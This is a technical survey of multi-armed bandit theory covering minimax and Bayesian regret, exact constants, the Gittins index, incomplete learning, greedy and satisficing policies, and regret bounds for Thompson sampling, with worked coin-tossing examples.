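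Attaining the constant does not guarantee low regret at any particular horizon, and the usual worst-case guarantee for KL-UCB contains an extra √(log T) factor. KL-UCB-Switch, a 2022 method, attains the constant and removes that factor by using the KL-UCB bound for actions that have been tried only a few times and the MOSS bound for the others.

### Bayes-optimality

The Bayes-optimal policy meets the strictest standard, because under its prior no learner has a lower Bayesian regret by any factor at all. Its own Bayesian regret is still positive. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two quantities in an identity:

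Bayesian regret of π = Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy + shortfall of π against the Bayes-optimal policy.

Suppose the learner knows that one coin has probability 0.5 and the other 0.6, and its prior gives each coin an equal chance of being the better one. Feldman proved in 1962 that the Bayes-optimal policy then always tosses the coin that is more likely to be better. By a normal approximation, this policy tosses the wrong coin about 50 times in total, however long the horizon, so its Bayesian regret is about 5. Explore-then-commit with 300 tosses of each coin has a regret of 37. Under this prior, no learner can avoid about 5 of that, and the other 32 comes from using a poor policy.

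This standard does not specify which prior the learner should choose or how to compute the policy. Backward induction computes the policy exactly by working from the last round to the first and finding the best action for every possible record. With independent Beta priors on two coins, a record reduces to four counts of successes and failures, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of these counts for T = 10,000.

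### The minimax theorem

Bayesian and worst-case regret look like rival measures, but they are equal at one point. Under regularity conditions,

min over π of ( max over θ of R_T(π, θ) ) = max over Q of ( min over π of BR_T(π, Q) ).

The left side is the minimax regret. The right side is the Bayesian regret of the best learner under the worst prior, where the learner's policy can depend on the prior.

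In a one-round game, a learner tosses one of two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 in an unknown order. If the prior gives probability p to the first coin being better, the best learner picks the coin more likely to be better and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1 · min(p, 1−p). The worst prior is p = 1/2, which gives 0.05. A learner that picks a coin at random has a regret of 0.05 in either order, and no learner has a lower worst-case regret. The minimax regret therefore equals the Bayesian regret under the worst prior.

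In general, the right side never exceeds the left. Under any prior, a minimax learner's average regret is at most its worst-case regret, and the best learner for that prior does at least as well as the minimax learner. This half of the theorem implies that a lower bound on Bayesian regret under any single prior is also a lower bound on minimax regret.

The other half comes from treating the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent who chooses the world and gains whatever the learner loses. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a short proof for finitely many worlds. Any randomised policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy d at the start, with some probability σ(d). If the opponent draws the world from Q, the expected regret is

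Σ_θ Σ_d Q(θ) · σ(d) · R_T(d, θ),

which is linear in Q and linear in σ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that it makes no difference which player commits first. If the opponent moves second, it can simply pick the worst world for the learner's policy, which gives the left side. If the learner moves second, it sees the prior, which gives the right side.

Lattimore and Szepesvári extend this to infinitely many worlds. They assume only that the number of actions is finite, and they take the maximum on the right over priors that put all their weight on finitely many worlds. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply when there are infinitely many deterministic policies, so they use a more general theorem by Sion. They first show that the set of distributions over policies is compact, which roughly means that a sequence in the set cannot approach a limit outside it.

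The theorem is useful because it turns Bayesian regret bounds into a worst-case bound. Suppose that for every prior, some learner has Bayesian regret at most B. The learner can depend on the prior, as Thompson sampling does. The theorem then implies that a single learner has regret at most B (or as close to B as desired) in every world.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use this for the adversarial bandit problem, in which an opponent fixes an arbitrary sequence of losses between 0 and 1 in advance. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action for the whole sequence. The prior is a distribution over these loss sequences. They analyze Thompson sampling by tracking P_t(a), the posterior probability that action a is best.

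1. Define F(P) = −2 Σ_a √P(a). This is −2√K when all actions are equally likely to be best and −2 when the learner is certain, so it can rise by at most 2√K in total.
2. In each round, the square of the expected regret is at most √K times the expected rise in F.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total regret is at most √(T · √K · 2√K) = √(2KT).

F replaces entropy in the original information-ratio argument. The new bound is √(2KT), half the best earlier bound of √(8KT). It also covers rewards with fixed distributions, because drawing all the rewards in advance gives one particular prior over reward sequences.

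The argument proves that a good learner exists but does not identify one. A best reply to the worst prior need not be a minimax policy. In the one-round game, always tossing the first coin is a best reply to the even prior, but its regret is 0.1 in one of the two worlds.

### Exact constants for two actions

For two actions, the minimax constant is known quite precisely. Researchers usually state it in units of √(DT), where D is the variance of a single reward. For coins, D is at most 0.25, so the unit is at most 50 at T = 10,000. Fabius and van Zwet found in 1970 that working out the minimax policy is virtually impossible for five or more rounds, so an exact formula is out of reach. The constant is easier to determine in the limit of long horizons.

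Vogel proved an upper bound of 0.752 in 1960 with a policy that alternates between the coins until their total rewards differ by 0.584√(DT), then plays only the leader. At T = 10,000, that difference is about 29. The worst case for this policy is a gap of 3.78√(D/T) between two coins with success probabilities near 0.5, which is 0.019 at the same T. Bather proved a lower bound of 0.612 in 1983.

Later work narrowed this range with the minimax theorem. *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit* (Kolnogorov, 2017) looks for the worst prior for normal rewards and computes the best learner's regret under it. Swapping the two actions, or adding the same amount to both means, leaves the regret unchanged, and mixing priors never makes the problem easier. The worst prior can therefore treat the two actions alike and spread the overall level of the rewards evenly. That leaves only the size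 of the gap between the two means to specify. Kolnogorov assumes a single size, with either action equally likely to be better.

Backward induction then gives the regret for each gap. For a learner that can change actions only 50 times, the maximum regret is about 0.65, at a gap of 3.2√(D/T). If the learner can change actions at every round, the constant is about 0.637, so processing 50,000 items in 50 batches of 1,000 adds about 2% to the worst-case regret. As the batches shrink, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation.

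| Worst-case regret for two actions | In units of √(DT) | At T = 10,000, for coins |
|---|---|---|
| Bather's lower bound | 0.612 | 31 |
| Minimax limit for normal rewards | 0.637 | 32 |
| Vogel's alternating policy | 0.752 | 38 |
| Mirror descent, in simulations | about 2.0 | 100 |
| General bound √(2KT) | 4 | 200 |
| Mirror descent, proven bound | 4.710 | 236 |

Kobzar and Kohn (2022), in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, solve a simpler case, where the two coins' probabilities add up to one. They obtain the leading terms of the minimax regret from a linear heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a rod. A failure of one coin is then exactly as informative as a success of the other, so the learner gains the same information from either coin and can always toss the one that looks better. By a normal approximation, its worst-case regret is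 about 0.53√(DT), or 26 at T = 10,000. The difference between 26 and 32 is roughly the regret added when the learner also has to explore.

### When a constant matters more than the rate

All the upper bounds in the table grow like √T, but they are up to seven times the minimax limit. When regret grows like √T, average regret per round falls like 1/√T, so an algorithm with c times the regret needs c² times as many rounds to reach the same average. In the simulations, mirror descent's worst-case regret was about three times the minimax limit, so it needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

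Logarithmic factors are often smaller than the constants beside them. In their textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a regret bound of 8√(KT log T) for a standard UCB method, apart from a small extra term, and one of 39√(KT) for MOSS. The MOSS bound grows more slowly with T, but it is larger until T passes about 20 billion. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about 7,700 for UCB and 12,300 for MOSS. The MOSS bound is useless here if gaps are at most 1, because regret then cannot exceed 10,000.

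Even the difference between log T and √T may show only at large T. On the coins of 0.5 and 0.6, Vogel's policy needs about 292 tosses of each coin to reach its threshold at T = 10,000 and almost never picks the wrong one, so its regret is about 29. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 45. Vogel's threshold grows like √T, so at T = 1,000,000 the policy's regret is about 292 and the formula gives 68. The two values are equal near T = 30,000.

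### Bandit convex optimisation: the rate in T without the rate in d

When the actions form a continuum, the dimension d of the action space takes the place of K. In stochastic bandit convex optimisation, the learner picks a point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and sees the value of an unknown loss function there, plus noise of variance 1. The function is convex, so every local minimum is global, and its slope is at most 1. For long horizons the minimax regret grows like √T, but how it grows with d remains open.

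The best upper bound is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (Rajaraman and Han, July 2026) proved a lower bound of order d^(4/3)√T for horizons of at least d^(10/3). For a long time before that, the best general lower bound was of order d√T, which comes from linear functions. Linear functions are the hardest case when the learner sees noisy slopes, so it was plausible that they were also the hardest when the learner sees noisy values, but the new bound shows that some convex functions are harder. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, two OpenAI models, developed the hard functions and the proof under Rajaraman and Han's guidance.

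The lower bound uses the easy half of the minimax theorem, so it needs only one prior under which every learner does badly. Each action has two halves, a and b, with d coordinates each. The loss function is a smoothed maximum of two terms.

- A bowl, ½‖a − u‖² − ½‖u‖², which is lowest where a equals a hidden target u.
- A tube, which grows with the distance between b and a multiple of Wa, where W is a hidden d × d matrix.

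When b is far from the right multiple of Wa, the tube term is larger, so the observed loss gives the learner almost no information about u. The learner gets information about the bowl only near the centre of the tube, and it can find the centre only by learning about W, which has d² unknown entries, while u has only d.

Even if the learner knows Wa only to within an error E larger than the width of the tube, it can stay inside the tube by scaling the whole action down towards zero, but this weakens the signal about u. More effort on W therefore reduces the effort needed on u. Rajaraman and Han give a heuristic calculation that ignores constants and logarithms, in which ε is both the scale of the loss function and the width of the tube.

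1. Learning W to within E in all d directions takes d³/E² rounds, each with a regret of about E.
2. Learning u then takes d²E²/ε⁴ rounds, each with a regret of about ε.
3. The total regret is d³/E + d²E²/ε³. It is smallest at E = ε · d^(1/3), where it equals d^(8/3)/ε.
4. The number of rounds at that point is about d^(8/3)/ε², so the regret is d^(4/3)√T.

The proof makes this rigorous by bounding how much information any learner can gather about W, and how much it can gather about u while W remains uncertain.

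For horizons between d² and d^(10/3), the learner does better by not learning W, and the lower bound is √d · T^(3/4). This matches the guarantee of a method Flaxman and colleagues published in 2005, so that method is rate-optimal in this range. In 100 dimensions, the range runs from 10,000 to about 4.6 million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, at a million rounds the T^(3/4) method guarantees regret of about 316,000, while d^(3/2)√T is a million, no better than the trivial limit. Although the T^(3/4) guarantee grows faster with T, it remains the better one until T reaches d⁴, or 100 million.

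The gap between the lower bound's d^(4/3) and the upper bound's d^(3/2) is a factor of d^(1/6), which is about 2 in 100 dimensions and 10 in a million. Before the new result, the gap was √d, which is 10 in 100 dimensions. Rajaraman and Han conjecture that the upper bound is the true rate, but they cannot prove this with their prior, because they also give a method with regret of order d^(4/3)√T, up to logarithms, on every function in the family. Adding more tubes does not obviously help. If two tubes constrain the same coordinates, there is usually no point that lies in both and has a low loss. If each tube has its own coordinates, the learner can find them one at a time, so the difficulty adds up instead of multiplying.

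## How much regret is unavoidable when the prior is correct?

A prior is correct when the world really is a random draw from it. The regret a learner should then expect is its Bayesian regret, which splits into two parts:

BR_T(π, Q) = T · E_Q[μ_max] − E[X_1 + X_2 + … + X_T].

Bayesian regret is the expected reward of someone who knows the best action from the start, minus the expected reward of the learner's policy. *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) defines it this way. The policy does not affect the first term, so over a fixed horizon, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest expected total reward. Worst-case regret has no such equivalence, because the reward of the best action differs from world to world. For example, if one possible world gives zero reward whatever the learner does, all policies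 have the same worst-case reward of zero, but their worst-case regrets can still differ.

### A known coin and an unknown coin

Even the Bayes-optimal policy has positive regret, because regret is measured against a policy that uses information the learner lacks at the start. Suppose a learner chooses one of two coins to toss in each of three rounds. Coin C is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. Coin U gives the same reward with an unknown probability, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Someone who knew U's probability would always toss the better coin and earn 0.651 per round on average, or 1.954 in total.

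Backward induction finds the best policy in four steps.

1. With one round left, the learner tosses the coin with the higher mean. If U has paid s times in n tosses, its posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2).
2. With two rounds left, suppose the first toss of U paid, so its mean is 2/3. Tossing U again earns 0.667 now. In the last round the learner expects 0.75 from U if this toss pays, and otherwise switches to C. The total is 0.667 + 0.500 + 0.183 = 1.350. Tossing C first would give 1.217, so the learner stays with U.
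3. If the first toss of U failed, its mean is 1/3. Tossing C twice earns 1.100 and tossing U again earns 0.883 in total, so the learner moves to C for good.
4. In the first round, tossing U is worth 0.5 + ½ · 1.350 + ½ · 1.100 = 1.725. Tossing C is worth only 1.658.

Suppose a learner has three tosses to divide between two coins. Coin C pays 1 with known probability 0.55, and coin U pays 1 with an unknown probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Bayes-optimal policy tosses U first, although C pays more on average, and earns 1.725 in expectation. A learner that knew U's probability would earn 1.954, so the regret is 0.229. A learner that maximises its immediate reward tosses C three times and has a regret of 0.304. The Bayes-optimal policy can lose reward whether U is worse or better than C. If U pays with probability 0.2, the policy wastes tosses on it and loses 0.43 on average. If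 U pays with probability 0.9, the policy sometimes switches to C after an unlucky toss and loses 0.10 on average.

With one known and one unknown coin, the computation needed to find the Bayes-optimal policy grows only like T². Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook compares this policy with a stopping rule based on confidence bounds, using T = 500 and a known coin with probability 0.5. Their plot of regret against the unknown coin's true probability shows no clear winner.

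### Why regret under a smooth prior grows like (log T)²

At longer horizons, the lowest possible Bayesian regret depends mainly on how much probability the prior puts on small gaps between actions. If two actions' mean rewards differ by Δ, a good learner's regret over T rounds is, up to constants, the smaller of TΔ and (log T)/Δ. The TΔ term applies when the gap is too small to detect, and (log T)/Δ is the Lai–Robbins rate.

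Suppose the gap Δ between the mean rewards of two arms has a smooth density, with a positive value h near zero. Over T rounds, regret is on the order of TΔ for small gaps and (log T)/Δ for larger ones. These two expressions are equal at Δ = √((log T)/T). Averaging over the prior, gaps below this value contribute regret on the order of h log T, and gaps above it contribute on the order of h(log T)².

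- Gaps below that point contribute h · T · ½ · (log T)/T = ½ · h · log T.
- Gaps between that point and 1 contribute h · log T · ∫ dΔ/Δ, which is about ½ · h · (log T)².

The second term dominates. Halving the gap halves the probability that the prior produces a gap of that size but doubles the regret, so each halving contributes the same amount, of order log T. The number of halvings between a gap of 1 and the crossing point also grows like log T, so the total is of order (log T)². At T = 10,000, the crossing point is 0.03 and there are about five halvings.

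Tze Leung Lai proved the exact rate in 1987. Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, give his result in the form

lowest Bayesian regret ≈ ½ · (log T)² · Σ_a E[h_a(best of the others)],

where h_a is the prior density of action a's parameter at the value that would tie with the best other action. For coins the parameter is the log-odds, log(μ/(1−μ)). If the density is over the mean μ instead, a factor of μ(1−μ) has to go inside the expectation. For two coins with independent uniform priors, each coin then contributes 1/6, and the formula becomes (log T)²/6. This is 14 at T = 10,000 and 32 at T = 1,000,000, although lower-order terms still matter at such horizons.

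The Lai–Robbins theorem assumes low regret in every world, a condition the Bayes-optimal learner need not satisfy. The learner still cannot avoid the bound by neglecting some worlds, because a smooth prior gives similar weight to worlds where an action is slightly worse and nearby worlds where it is slightly better.

Lai also showed that a UCB method that ignores the prior attains the same leading term. The method's exploration bonus shrinks faster than usual as an action is tried more often. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a regret bound for this method in a fixed environment. The bound holds at every horizon, and its leading term has the Lai–Robbins constant.

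Other priors lead to other rates. The same integral gives the second and fourth rows of this table.

| Prior over two actions | Growth of the lowest Bayesian regret |
|---|---|
| Coins of 0.5 and 0.6 in unknown order | Bounded (about 5) |
| Smooth, but with no gaps below a fixed size | log T |
| Smooth, with gaps down to zero | (log T)² |
| Chance of a gap below Δ proportional to Δ^p, with p between 0 and 1 | T^((1−p)/2), up to logarithms |
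| Hardest prior for each horizon | √T |

The hardest prior puts its weight on gaps of about 1/√T, so the last row describes a different prior for each horizon. Lattimore and Szepesvári state that under any fixed prior, the lowest Bayesian regret divided by √T tends to zero, but that a single prior exists under which the lowest Bayesian regret eventually exceeds T^(1/2−ε) for every ε > 0.

Simple regret depends on a narrower range of gaps. In a fixed world, the best achievable simple regret falls exponentially with T. Komiyama and colleagues show that under a smooth prior it falls only like 1/T, because gaps of order 1/√T have prior probability of order 1/√T, and a wrong recommendation there adds regret of about 1/√T. For two coins with uniform priors, their formula gives 1/(3T), or about 0.00003 at T = 10,000. Their method attains this rate by trying every action equally often in a short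 first stage, dropping the clearly inferior ones, and dividing the remaining rounds among the rest.

### Bounds at finite horizons

Lai's theorem applies in the limit as the horizon T grows. In *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023), Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues proved the first upper bounds of order log T and (log T)² that hold at every horizon. The log T bound contains the average of 1/Δ over the prior, which grows with T if small gaps Δ are likely. They analyse BayesUCB, which takes the action with the largest value of posterior mean + √(2v log T), where v is the posterior variance. The argument below is for normal rewards with variance 1 and independent normal priors with variance s².

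1. After n tries of an action, v = 1/(1/s² + n). The prior is therefore worth 1/s² observations of each action.
2. While all the confidence bounds hold, the learner takes an inferior action only if its gap is at most twice the bonus. This limits the number of tries to 8(log T)/Δ² − 1/s².
3. Multiplying by Δ and averaging over the prior's gaps gives a bound of order (log T)².

For two actions with equal prior means and s = 1, the new bound is below 900 at T = 10,000, while the leading term of an earlier bound of order √(T log T) is about 2,400. Neither is likely to be close to the actual regret. The new bound's leading constant is 16 times the one a Lai-type calculation gives for normal rewards.

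The bound improves when the prior is informative. With s = 0.1, the prior is equivalent to 100 observations of each action. If the prior means are four prior standard deviations apart, the leading term is 2% of its value for equal means, because small gaps are rare. These reductions matter less as T grows, since the prior remains equivalent to the same number of observations while the number of tries needed keeps rising. In simulations with normal rewards and 1,000 rounds, BayesUCB had lower regret than a comparable UCB method that did not use the prior in every setting Atsidakou and colleagues tried.

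The leading term also shrinks when the prior is very wide, because most gaps are then large. But when two actions have equal prior means, the first round alone has an expected regret of 0.56s, whichever action the learner takes. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a lower bound, valid for every horizon, which shows that a wide prior causes a similar unavoidable initial regret when rewards are linear in an unknown vector.

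Atsidakou and colleagues noted that no logarithmic lower bounds on Bayesian regret existed for finite horizons. Nobody appears to have since proved a finite-horizon (log T)² lower bound for K independent actions. The newer finite-horizon results have a different form. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives a lower bound of c√(K·T·H/log K), where H is the entropy that remains about the best option after a scientific model has informed the prior. In its example of dosing the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, the model reduces this entropy from 2.08 to 1.31 nats. The ratio of the two suggests that a learner without the model needs up to 1.59 times as many badly dosed treatment cycles to reach the same average regret. A bound of order √T can hold only for priors that are hard at the horizon in question, so it does not replace Lai's rate for a fixed prior.

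### Discounting and the Gittins index

The Bayes-optimal policy becomes much simpler if the game never ends and the reward in round t is weighted by α^(t−1), where the discount factor α is between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a game without discounting that stops after each round with probability 1 − α, so it lasts 1/(1−α) rounds on average. Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, point out that minimising discounted regret is again the same as maximising discounted reward.

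In 1979 John Gittins proved that if the actions are independent under the prior, the best policy computes one number for each action from that action's own record and takes the action with the highest number. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain this number, called the Gittins index, as the value of an equivalent option without uncertainty. They illustrate it with Pandora's box, a search problem from economics. A player can open boxes at a cost of 1 each and then keep one prize. One box is already open and contains 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty.

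If the player could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening it would just break even. For box 1, ½ · (14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12, and for box 2, ⅕ · (18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. Under the index rule, the player therefore opens box 2 first and then, if it is empty, box 1. This earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 in the opposite order. Box 1 is still available afterwards, so trying the riskier box first gives up little.

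In a bandit problem, the Gittins index of an action is the highest fee per round at which a player would still agree to take the action at least once, with the right to stop at any time. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove Gittins's theorem using such fees.

1. Charge the player the index of whichever action it takes. Whenever the index of an action falls below its current fee, lower the fee to match, and never raise it again.
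2. No policy can then make a profit on average, so its expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted fees it pays.
3. Each action has its own sequence of fees, which never rises, and the policy affects only how these sequences interleave. Discounted fees are highest when the player pays the largest ones first.
4. Taking the action with the highest index does exactly this. It also breaks even, because the player never abandons an action while its index is above the fee. No other policy can therefore earn more.

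The proof relies on geometric discounting, under which an action's index does not change while the learner takes other actions. With a fixed horizon, the index depends on the number of rounds left, and the Bayes-optimal policy is generally not an index policy. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, consider finding the optimal policy computationally hopeless when the actions are dependent under the prior. For normal rewards and priors, a learner can still use an index calculated for the remaining rounds. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves that this strategy has near-optimal fixed-world regret, and its experiments suggest that one version improves on UCB and Thompson sampling.

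### Incomplete learning

A discounting learner that plays optimally may never find out which action is best. For coins C and U with a discount factor of 0.9, the index of C is 0.55 and the index of U starts at about 0.70, so the learner tosses U first. If that toss fails, the index of U falls to about 0.50 and the learner moves to C. Tosses of C give no information about U, so the index of U stays at about 0.50 and the learner never returns to it. In about 10% of draws from the prior, U is the better coin and its first toss fails.

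The learner has made no error by its own standard, because with a discount factor of 0.9, all future rewards together are worth about ten rounds, too few to justify another toss of U. Without discounting, however, this policy's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, because in those 10% of cases it loses some reward in every round from the second onwards.

Michael Rothschild described this effect in 1974 for a shop that experiments with two prices and can settle permanently on the less profitable one. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) shows more generally that the Bayes-optimal player in discounted bandit problems settles on an inferior action with positive probability. This does not happen in every problem with discounting. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows under general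 conditions that the optimal player's beliefs converge, but to the truth only in some problems.

### Settling for a good enough action

Satisficing means deliberately giving up the search for the best action. It is most useful when there are too many actions to try. Russo and colleagues study an extreme case with infinitely many actions, each with a fixed reward that one try reveals exactly. The prior treats each reward as uniform between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling never takes the same action twice, because any model it samples contains an untried action better than everything it has found. It loses 1/2 per round on average, so its discounted regret is 1/(2(1−α)), where α is the discount factor.

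Satisficing Thompson sampling also draws a world from the posterior and finds the best action in it, but if any previously tried action comes within a tolerance ε of that best action in the drawn world, it takes the earliest such action instead. In this example, it tries new actions until one gives a reward of at least 1 − ε, then repeats that action. The search takes about 1/ε tries, each with a regret of about 1/2, and the chosen action then has an average regret of ε/2 per round for the equivalent of 1/(1−α) rounds. The total discounted regret is smallest at ε = √(1−α), where it is at most 1/√(1−α). For α = 0.99, this bound is 10, compared with a regret of 50 for Thompson sampling.

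The Bayes-optimal policy for this problem also settles for a suboptimal action. At α = 0.99 the index of an untried action is 0.909, so the policy keeps the first action with a reward of at least 0.909, and its discounted regret is 9.1. The simpler rule does almost as well in this example. Russo and colleagues also simulated four problems with 250 actions, three of them with noisy rewards, and found that satisficing reduced regret faster than Thompson sampling in the early rounds.

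### When greedy choice does well

A greedy learner that uses a correct prior can still fail badly when there are few actions. Suppose the prior for coin 1 is a uniform prior updated on one success, with mean 2/3, and the prior for coin 2 is uniform, with mean 1/2. The greedy learner tosses coin 1 until its failures exceed its successes by two. In about 61% of runs this never happens, so the learner never tosses coin 2. Those runs alone add 0.015 per round to the Bayesian regret, or 152 over 10,000 rounds. Lai's formula gives a regret of 14 for the best policy under this prior.

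*Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) proves that greedy choice has linear Bayesian regret whenever the actions have independent priors with positive density everywhere between 0 and 1. The proof uses the difference between the two posterior means, coin 1's minus coin 2's, which starts at 1/6 in this example. Its expected value stays at 1/6 after any number of tosses, because a Bayesian learner cannot expect its estimates to rise or fall on average. The difference is zero or negative when the learner first switches to coin 2, and it can never exceed 1, so the probability that the learner never switches is at least 1/6. In those runs the learner learns nothing about coin 2, and there is a fixed chance that coin 2 is much better than coin 1.

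With many actions, abandoning a good one matters less because others are nearly as good. Bayati and colleagues showed in 2020 that the greedy learner's Bayesian regret is of order m + T/m, up to logarithms, for m coins with independent uniform priors or other priors with similar weight near 1. The m comes from tossing every coin once at the start. The T/m arises because some of the coins have probabilities within about 1/m of 1, and each of these has a fair chance of never looking bad enough to abandon, so the learner ends up losing about 1/m per round. With about √T coins, the regret is of order √T up to logarithms, which is near-optimal for that number of coins. For any fixed m, the T/m term is linear in T, which agrees with the result for few actions.

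*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves the same rate for a learner that picks each coin with probability proportional to exp(η · average), where η rises slowly over time. With few coins, such a rule can have linear regret because it ignores how much evidence supports each average. With many coins, when the rule doesn't pick the leading coin, it usually picks another good one. Overman and Bayati offer this as a possible explanation for why training language models on checkable answers can work without deliberate exploration, but they call it a structural analogy, not a result about such training. In their simulations, tossing every coin once at the start hurts performance when there are many coins. Learners that skip this step and rank coins by posterior mean do better than Thompson sampling at large m if they have prior information about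 individual coins, even if it is noisy.

Greedy choice can also be optimal when all reasonable choices are about equally informative. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) calculates the leading term of Bayesian regret for a Gaussian problem whose horizon grows in proportion to its dimension. Thompson sampling and the greedy rule end up with the same uncertainty there, so the extra randomness in Thompson sampling increases regret without adding knowledge. If q is the correlation between the learner's estimates and the true values, regret per round is proportional to 1 − q for the greedy rule and 1 − q² for Thompson sampling. At q = 0.9, Thompson sampling has 1.9 times as much regret per round.

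## How do confidence bounds limit the regret of Thompson sampling?

The Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation, while Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the posterior in each round. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, bounded the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling using existing confidence bounds for UCB methods. The algorithm never computes these confidence bounds, which appear only in the proof.

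### The sampled action and the best action

Let H_t be the record of all actions and rewards before round t, A_t the action that Thompson sampling takes in that round, and A_best the best action in the true world. If the prior is correct, then for every action a,

P(A_t = a | H_t) = P(A_best = a | H_t).

The proof starts with the distribution of the true world given the record, which is the posterior because the prior is correct. The learner draws its own world from the same posterior. A_best is the best action in the true world and A_t is the best action in the drawn one, so they have the same distribution given the record. They can still differ in any round, because the two worlds are independent given the record.

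Thompson sampling resembles a behaviour in people that psychologists called "probability matching". Koehler (2026), in *Lecture 5*, quotes a 1954 paper on people who had to predict whether a light would flash. When it flashed 75% of the time, they predicted a flash about 75% of the time. They were therefore right in about 62.5% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always predicted a flash. Matching lowers their accuracy without giving them more information, because they see whether the light flashes whatever they predict. A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it takes, so it can learn something by taking an action that is less likely to be the best.

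Let U_t(a) be any quantity that depends only on the record and the action, such as an upper confidence bound. A_t and A_best have the same distribution given the record, so U_t(A_t) and U_t(A_best) have the same average. In the earlier example with 100 tosses of coin A and 400 of coin B, the upper bounds were 0.80 and 0.75, and A was the better coin with probability 3.5%. The average upper bound is then 0.035 × 0.80 + 0.965 × 0.75 = 0.752, both for the coin that Thompson sampling tosses and for the better coin.

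Adding one of these equal averages and subtracting the other leaves the expected loss in a round unchanged:

E[μ(A_best) − μ(A_t)] = E[μ(A_best) − U_t(A_best)] + E[U_t(A_t) − μ(A_t)].

The first term is the amount by which the best action's mean exceeds its upper bound. It is at most zero whenever the bound holds. The second is the amount by which the upper bound exceeds the mean of the action the learner takes, and it shrinks as the learner takes that action more often.

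A UCB method satisfies a similar inequality, but only for the bound it uses, because the argument relies on the method taking the action with the highest bound. A poorly chosen bound increases the method's regret. For Thompson sampling, the equation holds for every choice of U_t, so a researcher can choose the one that gives the best regret bound without changing the algorithm's behaviour.

### The proof for K actions

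Suppose there are K actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The prior can be any distribution over such problems, and the actions need not be independent under it. For an action taken n times so far, let the upper and lower bounds be its average observed reward plus and minus √(c/n), where c = 2 + 6 log T. Cut the bounds off at 1 and 0, and use 1 and 0 for an untried action.

1. For each action, the probability that its mean ever lies outside its bounds during the T rounds is at most 1/T. For all K actions together it is at most K/T. Such failures can affect at most T rounds, so they add at most K to the regret.
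2. While the bounds hold, the first term of the split is at most zero. The second is at most the distance between the upper and lower bounds of the action taken.
3. This distance is at most 1 on the first try and 2√(c/n) after n tries. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, the distances for an action that the learner takes N_T(a) times add up to at most 1 + 4√c · √N_T(a).
4. The numbers N_T(a) add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of their square roots is at most √(KT).

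Adding these pieces gives

BR_T ≤ 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)).

The bound on Thompson sampling's regret over T rounds with K actions is of order √(KT log T), the same as the guarantee for a standard UCB method. At T = 10,000, the bound is about 4,290 for two actions and 9,590 for ten, the latter barely below the trivial limit of 10,000.

### Removing the logarithm

The logarithm appears because step 1 requires every bound to hold in every round with high probability. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu drop this requirement and use the same split with the narrower bound of MOSS. This bound fails more often, so they calculate how large the failures are on average.

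1. In any round, the best action's mean exceeds its bound by at most 6√(K/T) on average. Over T rounds this adds at most 6√(KT).
2. Overestimates smaller than 2√(K/T) add at most 2√(KT) in total, so only larger ones need attention. An action's bound exceeds its mean by u or more for roughly 3 log(Tu²/K)/u² tries. Adding this up over all larger values of u gives about 5.1√(T/K) per action, or 5.1√(KT) for K actions. With a small allowance for unlucky averages, the overestimates come to at most 7.6√(KT).

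The result is

BR_T ≤ 14√(KT)

for every prior over rewards between 0 and 1. At T = 10,000 this is about 1,980 for two actions and 4,430 for ten. Unlike MOSS, Thompson sampling doesn't use the horizon, so the same learner satisfies the bound at every T.

No bound that holds for every prior can improve on the order √(KT), because under some priors every learner has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. The constant could improve more, since 14 is 280 times the 1/20 in this lower bound. The information-based argument behind the √(2KT) bound already reduces the constant to √2, about a tenth of 14. A bound that covers every prior can also be far above the regret under an easy prior.

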